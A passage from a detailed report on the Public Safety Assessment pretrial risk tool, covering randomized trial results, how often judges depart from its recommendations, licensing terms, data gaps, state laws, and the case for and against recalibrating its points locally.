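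The commissioner mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return with no payment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published counts for 1,891 people's first arrests in the first year of the trial, which give these rates:

| | Without the report (943 cases) | With the report (948 cases) |
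|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Each of these differences is small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error for missed hearings is about four points either way, so a modest effect could have gone undetected in the first-year data.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, which gives the final results for the whole trial, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found new arrests in 28% of cases with the PSA report and 27% of cases without it. They found no significant effect on missed hearings, new violent arrests, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

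The report affected decisions, although the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. Commissioners became somewhat more lenient with people who had low scores and stricter with people who had high scores. Among people in NCA band 5, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the report and 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was due to more people getting cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%.

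Danser and colleagues offer two best guesses for why outcomes stayed the same. The PSA may not have separated people well by risk in Dane County, where failure rates rose only modestly from one score to the next. Bail decisions may also rarely change behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would miss court or be arrested again under one bail decision but not under another.

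The second explanation could account for the result on its own. In the first-year data, the report brought about 6 in every 100 decisions into line with the recommendation. If 5% of the people affected behaved differently as a result, that would be about 3 people in every 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect. For the same reason, a more accurate score would have done little to reduce missed hearings or arrests, though it could still have spared some people unnecessary money bail.

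### How often judges depart from the recommendation

In Utah's trial, by contrast, judges made the first decision alone and without a hearing, using an online file with the charges and the arresting officer's statement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests in four counties. The next table compares its figures with those for Dane County from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Each number is a share of all cases in the group.

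| | Dane, no report | Dane, report | Utah, no report | Utah, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stricter than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Seeing the report raised agreement with the tool's recommendations by about six percentage points in both Dane and Utah. Most decisions that departed from the recommendations were more lenient in Dane and stricter in Utah. When the commissioner in Dane saw a recommendation for cash bail, he or she still granted a signature bond 48% of the time. Utah judges who saw a recommendation for release on a promise to return still set cash bail about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% without the report.

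The commissioner in Dane often had good reason to depart from the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the commissioner required cash bail from someone who would have done well without it, or released someone on a signature who then failed. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that requirement, but random assignment gave the cases with and without the report the same mix of people, so the researchers could estimate the difference in total errors. The report left the commissioner's error rate unchanged. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors than the commissioner made, for both missed hearings and new violent arrests, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have done well without it.

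Utah's figures suggest the tool could have helped judges there identify people less likely to be arrested again. Among people for whom judges set cash bail without seeing the report, 14.0% of those the tool would have released were arrested again, compared with 23.1% of the rest. Overall, the arrest rate works out at about 16% without the report and 17% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

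Evidence from other places is thinner. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025), in *Detention or Dissent*, observed 330 virtual detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. The judge often departed from the PSA's recommendations, and detained most defendants or released them under the strictest monitoring, including many whom the PSA rated lower risk. Departures were linked to signs of danger, such as already being under monitoring and facing more charges. Because the study covered only detention hearings, it offers little evidence about the many people in New Jersey whom prosecutors do not try to detain. In New York City, which uses a different tool, judges also do not follow the tool's recommendations, according to Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*.

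Judges' own accounts are more favorable. In a 2018 survey summarized by APPR, 79% of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions. This is compatible with Utah's figures, because a judge can read the scores every time and still set cash bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them."

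Explaining the score better may not change this. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight judges who regularly used the PSA while the judges worked through invented cases. After each decision, the researchers showed how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different, which could have warned the judges that it depended on a single conviction or birthday. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones, then disregarded them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant, and none changed a decision. Eight judges are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers did not test local failure rates, which describe real people with the same score and may be easier to use.

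### How a wrong rate could reach a defendant

Dane's matrix shows how an error in the data could affect a person. It recommended a signature bond if the FTA and NCA bands were both 4 or lower, and cash bail otherwise. The hypothetical 22-year-old is in FTA band 4 and NCA band 5, so the matrix would recommend cash bail. Once he turned 23, it would recommend a signature bond.

The developers' figures put the chance of a new arrest at 30% just below that line and 48% just above it. Danser and colleagues' summary gives no local rate for band 5, but new arrests occurred in about 28% of all cases, and the rate rose only modestly with the score. So the local rate in band 5 was probably well below 48%, and the line probably separated people with similar risks.

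The commissioner could ignore the recommendation, and often did. Still, giving the commissioner the report meant that about 13 more of every 100 people in band 5 had to post cash bail. People who can raise $500 lose the use of that money until the case ends, and those who can't may stay in jail, though the trial found no significant change in average jail time.

The error would have a greater effect where the score leads to a consequence without a judge's decision, as with Kentucky's automatic releases and Multnomah County's phone check-ins. Strict judges also weaken the score's influence unevenly. In Utah, they would rarely reject a recommendation that overstates risk but would often reject one that correctly favors release.

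Underestimating risk can also do harm. If a county's FTA bands understate how often people miss hearings, the county may offer reminders or rides to too few people, and those who miss court then face a warrant.

### Rules learned from the trials

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) used the trial data to examine whether Dane County could improve the violence flag or the matrix while limiting the chance of making things worse.

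Under the existing rules, everyone with 4 or more violence points gets the flag, so the data include no cases in which a commissioner received an unflagged report on someone with 5 points. The researchers estimated the effect of showing the report at each point total by comparing the trial's two groups. They then extended the pattern for unflagged people to higher totals, assuming that the effect could change by only a limited amount with each extra point. They chose the cutoff with the best result in the worst case that the data allowed.

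The method would raise the cutoff from 4 points to 6, the highest total anyone in the data had. That would remove 95% of the flags, including the one the 22-year-old gets after a bar fight. The method supports this change only if a new violent arrest is judged less than 11 times as bad as a flag. Above that, it keeps the official cutoff. The data could not rule out roughly one additional violent arrest for every 11 flags removed.

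The researchers also tried new weights for the violence points while keeping the cutoff at 4. When they treated a violent arrest and a flag as equally bad, prior violent convictions got no points. When they treated a violent arrest as at least five times as bad as a flag, they got the official weights.

Even the higher cutoff no longer looks like a safe improvement once the calculation includes commissioners' decisions. When Ben-Michael and colleagues assigned the penalty to cash bail instead of the flag, they found no change that was safe at any level of statistical confidence, mainly because the report had so little effect on decisions. The result for the matrix was similar. Nobody in band 5 or 6 had ever received a signature-bond recommendation, so there was little evidence about making the matrix more lenient, and the evidence for making it stricter was too noisy. The method left the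 matrix unchanged except when the researchers gave a violent arrest no more weight than a recommendation of cash bail.

The expected gain is therefore fewer flags, with no predicted drop in violent arrests. The study also shows that one county's data can give only limited support for new rules, since the 1,891 cases included only 109 new violent arrests. It does not show that Dane's official cutoffs are right, because a method designed to avoid making things worse keeps the existing rule when the evidence is weak.

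*Triage Score* uses the Utah data and questions what the PSA predicts. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to fail if released without bail, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would help. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four types:

- people who would not be arrested again under either decision
- people who would be arrested only if released without bail
- people who would be arrested only if the judge set cash bail, for example because jail cost them a job
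- people who would be arrested under either decision

Cash bail prevents an arrest only for the second type, but the second and fourth types have the same risk score. So two people in band 5 could need different treatment even if the county's failure rate for that band were exactly right.

The paper estimates a decision rule with at most two levels of yes-or-no questions, then varies the weights given to bail, new arrests and unnecessary strictness. It does not build a triage score or propose new PSA points or a new matrix. The best rule uses much less cash bail than Utah's judges did under some weights and more under others. The expected gain is measured in these weights, so it can't be converted into a number of arrests avoided. To adopt the method, a county would first have to decide how many unnecessary bail orders it would accept to prevent one arrest.

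### What no study has measured

No study appears to have measured what happens to people when a jurisdiction recalibrates the PSA. APPR's list of research includes validations, evaluations of adoption and surveys, but nothing that compares defendants before and after a county recalibrated. The New Jersey courts' change to their recommendations in May 2017 might have been a useful case, but it came only four months after the whole system changed, and the new rules were based on charges and repeat arrests instead of local failure rates.

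Dane County had the means to run such a test. According to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019), the county planned to give commissioners the report in every in-custody case from January 3, 2020, and to review its matrix that year. The matrix has since changed form, but once every case had a report, the county no longer had a comparison group to measure the revision's effect.

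A county could test recalibration simply by using the last digit of the case number to split cases into two equal groups. Judges would see the usual report in one group, and either local failure rates or a recommendation from a matrix redrawn to fit them in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point change in signature bonds among people in band 5, the county would need about 400 such people in each group. Detecting a fall in new arrests from 28% to 26% would take about 7,700 people in each group. A medium-sized county could therefore learn within a few years whether recalibration changes judges' decisions, but it would probably need to pool its cases with other counties' to learn whether recalibration reduces new arrests.

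## Why the points are left unchanged for years

Nobody has measured the effects of recalibrating the PSA, partly because courts rarely change how it scores people. The foundation published the points in 2016 and has not revised them since, and none of the jurisdictions described so far has re-weighted them. The foundation's control of the tool, poor records, undemanding laws and lenient validation studies help explain why the points have stayed the same. There are also serious arguments for leaving them alone.

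### One owner

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation owns the PSA. In *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, a federal information service, lists the tool as proprietary and tells jurisdictions to submit written consent before adopting it. Anyone who uses the official website now also accepts APPR's *Terms of Use*, last revised in November 2021.

Under these terms, a court must follow the foundation's instructions on which factors to include, how to define and weight them, and how to calculate the scores, unless the foundation expressly grants an exception in writing. A court may adapt the official materials only to run the PSA by those rules. It owns its adaptations, but the foundation receives a permanent right to use them.

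If the foundation checks compliance, a court has 21 days to produce documents that satisfy it. If the court fails, the foundation can give it seven days to stop claiming to use the PSA. The foundation can also withdraw its permission for "any reason or no reason at all." A court may not give the PSA another name, so a court that wants different points needs the foundation's agreement or a tool of its own.

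The same terms provide the PSA "as is", with no warranty that it suits a particular purpose, and cap damages at $500. The court therefore bears the risk that the points fit its defendants badly, but the foundation decides whether the points can change.

Some jurisdictions have departed from the standard version without changing the points. Multnomah County withholds the violence flag from judges, and Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's developers, designed Kentucky's risk labels, according to the Stanford Law School (2019) factsheet.

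The terms do not limit fair use under copyright law, so a university could probably estimate new weights and publish them, but putting those weights into a court's version of the PSA requires permission.

Some jurisdictions with their own tools have revised them after finding problems. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a review by the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, describes two. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers found that the scale for missed hearings was poorly calibrated by race and sex, and the county adopted their revised model, which largely corrected the problem. Minnesota's courts learned that their tool was less predictive for Black and Native American people. A committee compared three revised models and chose one that predicted better and showed no racial or gender bias.

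San Francisco's researchers also found that the relationship between PSA scores and outcomes differed across groups. But they advised the city to work closely with the developer so that changes to the scales would not invalidate the tool. Three places are too few to prove that ownership made the difference, since Allegheny and Minnesota may also have had better records or more money.

The foundation could revise the national points itself. According to the 2019 Stanford factsheet, researchers were still evaluating the tool and might revise it. The revisions since then have concerned how courts use the scores. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* summarizes improvements to the recommended implementation process, mainly for courts that adopted the tool before 2018.

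Ownership cannot explain everything, because the rules already allow a court to calculate its own failure rates and show them to judges.

### What the records allow

Calculating a PSA score requires only a person's record up to the arrest. To recalibrate, a court also needs to know when the person left jail, whether they missed a hearing, whether police arrested them again and when the case ended. Jails, courts and police often keep these facts in separate systems.

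In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues received 53,268 scored cases from six judicial districts but could use only 10,872 of them (20.4%) to test the tool. They left out four whole districts, with 35,125 cases, because the jail data were unreliable. They dropped another 7,271 cases from the remaining two districts for reasons such as a person never leaving jail or being free for less than three days.

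The main problem was the jails' release logs, which show when each person was released. Without a release date, researchers can't tell whether someone who never missed a hearing was out of jail and could have missed one. At least 40.5% of cases lacked a log, and in some counties 50% to 60% did. Many of the existing logs were handwritten or badly scanned, so software could not read them. Santa Fe County was missing fewer than 1% of its logs, but the researchers still found hundreds of cases there with errors such as inconsistent dates.

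These gaps leave some of the places that most need a local test without one. Grant County had the highest average NCA band in the state, at 3.74, and 26% of the people scored there received the violence flag, compared with 13% in the Thirteenth District. Grant County is in one of the excluded districts, so nobody knows whether its high scores are matched by high failure rates.

The records from the two usable districts include about 2,600 cases with a missed hearing and 2,200 with a new arrest or charge. That is enough to estimate local failure rates and probably new weights, so the usual objection to local fitting, small numbers, did not apply. But race was unknown for 64.6% of the sample, and the records identified only 78 people as Black and 275 as American Indian, so a court that changed the points could not have checked whether the new ones were fairer.

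Staffing is another constraint. Grodensky, Comfort and colleagues (2025), in *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the public safety assessment*, interviewed legal and community figures in seven counties. Counties that already had a pretrial services program were generally more likely to adopt the PSA and had fewer problems with staff and data. The interviews covered adoption, which is easier than recalibration. A county that struggled to produce scores is unlikely to have someone who can track outcomes for years and fit a regression.

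Counties can hire researchers, but that is expensive. Liz Hassett of Pennington County, South Dakota, told Policy Research Associates (2024) that every jurisdiction's tool "should be normed and validated for your own community", and that finding a university or research lab to do it would have been very costly and difficult. Pennington got its study through a partnership linked to a MacArthur Foundation program. Such partnerships usually produce a one-time study, but keeping failure rates up to date takes continuing work.

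RTI's plan to localize the PSA in six places might have spared counties much of this work, but no results appear to be public.

### What the law requires

California's statute regulating pretrial tools is *SB36* (California Legislature, 2019). A draft from March 2019, *Pretrial release* (California Legislature, 2019), was stricter. New Jersey's statute is *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2022). The professional association, NAPSA, publishes *Pretrial Standards* (2024).

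| Rules | Testing | Changes to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| California, March 2019 draft | At least every six months | Inputs must have been "evaluated, calibrated, and normalized" |
| California, as enacted | At least every three years | None required |
| New Jersey, section 2A:162-25 | None required | Since 2021, most marijuana charges may not count |
| NAPSA standards 2.8 and 2.11 | Use a validated tool and measure performance | None specified |
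| APPR's guidance | Before use or after one year, then every few years | Forbidden without the foundation's written permission |

California defines "validate" as measuring a tool's accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. An agency that gets poor results has still met this duty and may keep using the tool unchanged. For the measurements, it must use its own most recent data if it has any; otherwise it may use data from a similar California jurisdiction. A county without good records can therefore comply without learning its own failure rates.

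The draft requirement was stricter. It covered "each individual input criterion" as well as the whole tool, and it called for research showing that the criteria were accurate and reliable. An agency using the PSA might have had to drop or re-weight a factor that did not predict anything locally, which would have conflicted with the foundation's terms. The six-month interval would also have been far too short for most counties, since many cases would still have been open. Legislators removed the requirement without giving a reason in the bill texts.

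One part of the enacted law comes close to requiring recalibration. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, must publish a yearly report on pretrial release. For large and medium courts, it must include, for each risk level, the share of released people who made their court appearances and the share who faced no new charge. These are nearly the figures a judge would need to interpret a score, but the law does not require anyone to include them in the report the judge receives.

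The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* confirms that agencies must repeat the validation at least every three years and publish the studies. In the first round, the council itself tested four tools on cases from late 2019 through 2020, in counties ranging from fewer than 10,000 people to more than 10 million. In January 2023, the council sent legislators its legally required report on bias, *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing*.

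New Jersey's statute requires a tool that is "objective, standardized, and developed based on analysis of empirical data". The PSA met that description when the state adopted it, and this section of the law does not require retesting. The requirement that the tool be standardized may even favor leaving it unchanged.

Yet New Jersey is the one jurisdiction here whose legislature changed the score's inputs. A 2021 amendment bars tools from counting marijuana possession or the lesser marijuana distribution charges as risk factors. If the hypothetical 22-year-old's pending charge were for possessing marijuana, his NCA sum would fall from 7 to 4 and his band from 5 to 3. The legislature acted on a new view of marijuana, without a finding that such charges had stopped predicting arrests. The change also seems to conflict with APPR's scoring manual, which requires jurisdictions to define the factors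 as the original researchers did.

The NAPSA standards, which are professional guidance, call for validated assessments (Standard 2.8) and for performance measurement and feedback (Standard 2.11). According to Severson and Ferguson, the 2020 edition recommended repeating validation every two to three years. Another standard in the 2024 edition suggests an "adjusted actuarial approach", in which staff use what they learn about a person's background to help form a recommendation. This approach allows for local knowledge, but it depends on the judgment of individual officers and does not correct any error in the points.

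### A tool that keeps passing

Bernalillo County has tested the PSA more thoroughly than most places. Researchers at the University of New Mexico have reported on the tool there since 2018. *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) presents the full validation and summarizes the earlier reports. Severson and Ferguson repeated the validation three years later with more than twice as many cases.

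| Study | Cases | Missed hearing | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | First six months of use | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| November 2019 | 6,392 | 18.5% | 17.2% |
| June 2021 | 10,289 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| July 2024 | 22,387 | 25.1% | 19.2% |

The table gives some reason to wait before recalibrating. The 2018 study covered a short period and included open cases, so many people had not yet had time to miss a hearing. If the county had recalibrated then, it would have given judges a missed-hearing rate less than a third of the later one. But the rate of new charges has barely changed, so the county could have reported it with some confidence from the start.

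The rate of missed hearings also changed because the courts changed. It rose from 19.7% in cases opened before March 2020 to 29.7% in those opened over the next three years. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a state Supreme Court order of March 2022 that required regular status hearings for people out of custody. The county held 21 such hearings from 2017 to 2021 and 2,492 in 2022 and 2023, which gave people many more chances to miss one. The order can't explain any rise in the two years before it. Between the two periods, the odds of a missed hearing rose by about 70%, while judges continued to see the same six bands.

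Both validations found a problem with the age items. Being 22 or younger adds 2 points to the NCA sum, as much as a past sentence to incarceration. In the 2024 study, the correlation with new charges was 0.115 for a past sentence and −0.016 for age. The violence scale's extra point for people aged 20 or younger with a violent charge had a correlation of 0.012 with new violent charges. The age items also had no significant relationship with these outcomes when the researchers controlled for other factors, so young people's shorter records probably don't explain the weak correlations.

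In Bernalillo's matrix, the age points can change how closely the county supervises someone. If the 22-year-old's new charge were a felony, his FTA band of 4 and NCA band of 5 would place him at the fourth and highest level of supervision. Without the 2 points for age, he would be in NCA band 4 and at the third level. In the study, 26.9% of people with his scores had a new charge, compared with 25.3% of people one NCA band lower. People with his scores missed hearings slightly less often, at 29.9% compared with 31.4%. Closer supervision may have prevented some new charges and missed hearings, but the age points are a poor reason to impose it.

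Severson and Ferguson recommended that the state courts' administrative office study age and failure in more detail and then, if practicable, reduce the points, move the age cutoffs or delete the items. Each of these changes would break the PSA's core requirements unless the foundation agreed in writing. The researchers still concluded overall that the PSA was valid in Bernalillo County, because its AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, which they call "fair" to "good".

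A county could give points for something irrelevant and still get almost the same AUC, so a tool with a useless item can easily pass a test based on the AUC. The age points can change the order of two people's NCA sums only if one is under 23 and the other isn't. In Bernalillo, 12.3% of people were under 23, so this is true of about 22% of pairs. In the other 78%, both people get the same age points.

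Little changed afterwards. The county's courts had already revised their matrix in April 2023, replacing the label "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions" with "PML 4" (pretrial monitoring level 4) and changing some colors, but supervision stayed the same. In December 2025, Severson and colleagues repeated the finding about age in their statewide study. They mentioned no change to the items and recommended that New Mexico continue to use the PSA.

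The same study gives a reason for caution about deleting the age items. In the First and Thirteenth districts, the researchers used two machine-learning methods to rank factors by how much each helped predict new criminal activity, and age came first. This suggests that age matters in those districts, but the rankings do not show whether younger people were at higher or lower risk. The models could also use a person's exact age as well as the PSA's cutoff, so the rankings do not show that 2 points for being 22 or younger is right.

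The two sets of results also differ on missed hearings. In Bernalillo, a missed hearing in the past two years was more strongly linked to missing court (0.223) than an older one (0.151), which fits the PSA's points. In the other two districts, older missed hearings ranked first and recent ones near the bottom. Points refitted to Bernalillo's data might therefore do worse in Santa Fe, and New Mexico would have to choose between several sets of points and one compromise set.

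Validation studies rarely recommend more than adjustments. NAPSA reviewed 17 studies of pretrial tools, nine of them of the PSA, and found that none called for a jurisdiction to stop using its tool because of bias. The advice to Pennington County to stop basing release conditions on its failure-to-appear scores came after that review. Researchers can reasonably prefer a mediocre tool to none, which is the reason Minnesota's committee gave for keeping its old tool while it looked for a better one. But a study that compares a tool only with chance cannot show whether different points would be better.

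### The case for one set of points

The best argument for fixed points is that they let evidence accumulate across jurisdictions. Researchers have tested the same nine factors with the same values in more than a dozen places, so they could see that the violence flag is weak in several and that its rate varies widely. If every county had its own points, each set would depend on its own study, and small counties would have almost no evidence.

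This benefit is smaller than it looks. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that Bernalillo's results could not be compared with other jurisdictions', because the county scores only felonies and each place writes its own matrix and list of violent charges. A county could also keep the benefit while using local points, since its software already records the nine answers and could calculate the official score for researchers and a local one for judges.

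Consistency between courts is a matter of fairness. Two people with identical records get the same score in Phoenix and Newark, so neither can complain of a harsher local formula. According to APPR's *PSA Scoring App*, responsible use of the PSA promotes consistency and transparency. Critics can reply that defendants care more about what happens to them than about their score, and that local matrices already treat people with the same scores differently.

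Transparency is a weaker reason to leave the points unchanged, because it doesn't require every jurisdiction to use the same ones. APPR requires courts to show each person's result on all nine factors, which lets a defense lawyer check the arithmetic, but a county could do the same with local points. California's law requires agencies to publish the items and weights of whatever tool they use.

Fixed points may also protect courts from pressure. New Jersey's prosecutors wanted the tool to count gun possession as violent, and the courts changed the release recommendations instead. If judges or legislators could easily revise the points, any shocking crime might lead to demands for more points. Requiring new points to come from local data would guard against this, though people could still argue about which outcome to measure.

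The most difficult objection to local refitting is that the new points could reflect local policing. Suppose 20% of released people in a city commit a new offense, whatever their age. Police make an arrest for half of the offenses on the east side and a quarter of those on the west side, so the recorded arrest rates are 10% and 5%. If 80% of young defendants live on the east side but only 40% of older ones do, the recorded arrest rates will be 9% for young defendants and 7% for older ones. A local regression would then give points for youth, although young defendants are no more likely to offend than older ones.

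Pooling records from many places reduces the influence of any one police department's habits, but not of habits that most departments share. The developers also used arrest records, from 2001 to 2011. The national points may therefore contain the same kind of error, averaged over many cities, and be many years out of date.

National points can also be unfair to a local group. Severson and Ferguson found that Native American defendants in Bernalillo had significantly lower rates of new charges than other defendants with the same score, as did the 2021 study. A judge who assumes that everyone with the same score is equally risky would overestimate the risk these defendants pose. However, the researchers counted only charges in the county's two courts and would have missed any in tribal or federal court.

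The concern that refitting would build local policing patterns into the points hardly applies to missed hearings, which courts record themselves. Allegheny County's correction was to the failure to appear (FTA) scale. A county with this concern could refit the FTA points and leave the new criminal activity (NCA) points unchanged, although the refitted points would then reflect its judges' habits in issuing warrants.

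For new arrests, a county could give judges the rate of new felony charges, which depends less on officers' discretion to arrest people for minor offenses and covers the crimes that usually worry judges most. In Bernalillo, 30.2% of people in NCA band 6 had a new charge of any kind, but only 18.1% had a new felony charge, and fewer than 3% had one for a felony of the first three degrees. Severson and Ferguson recommend that future studies separate charges by severity.
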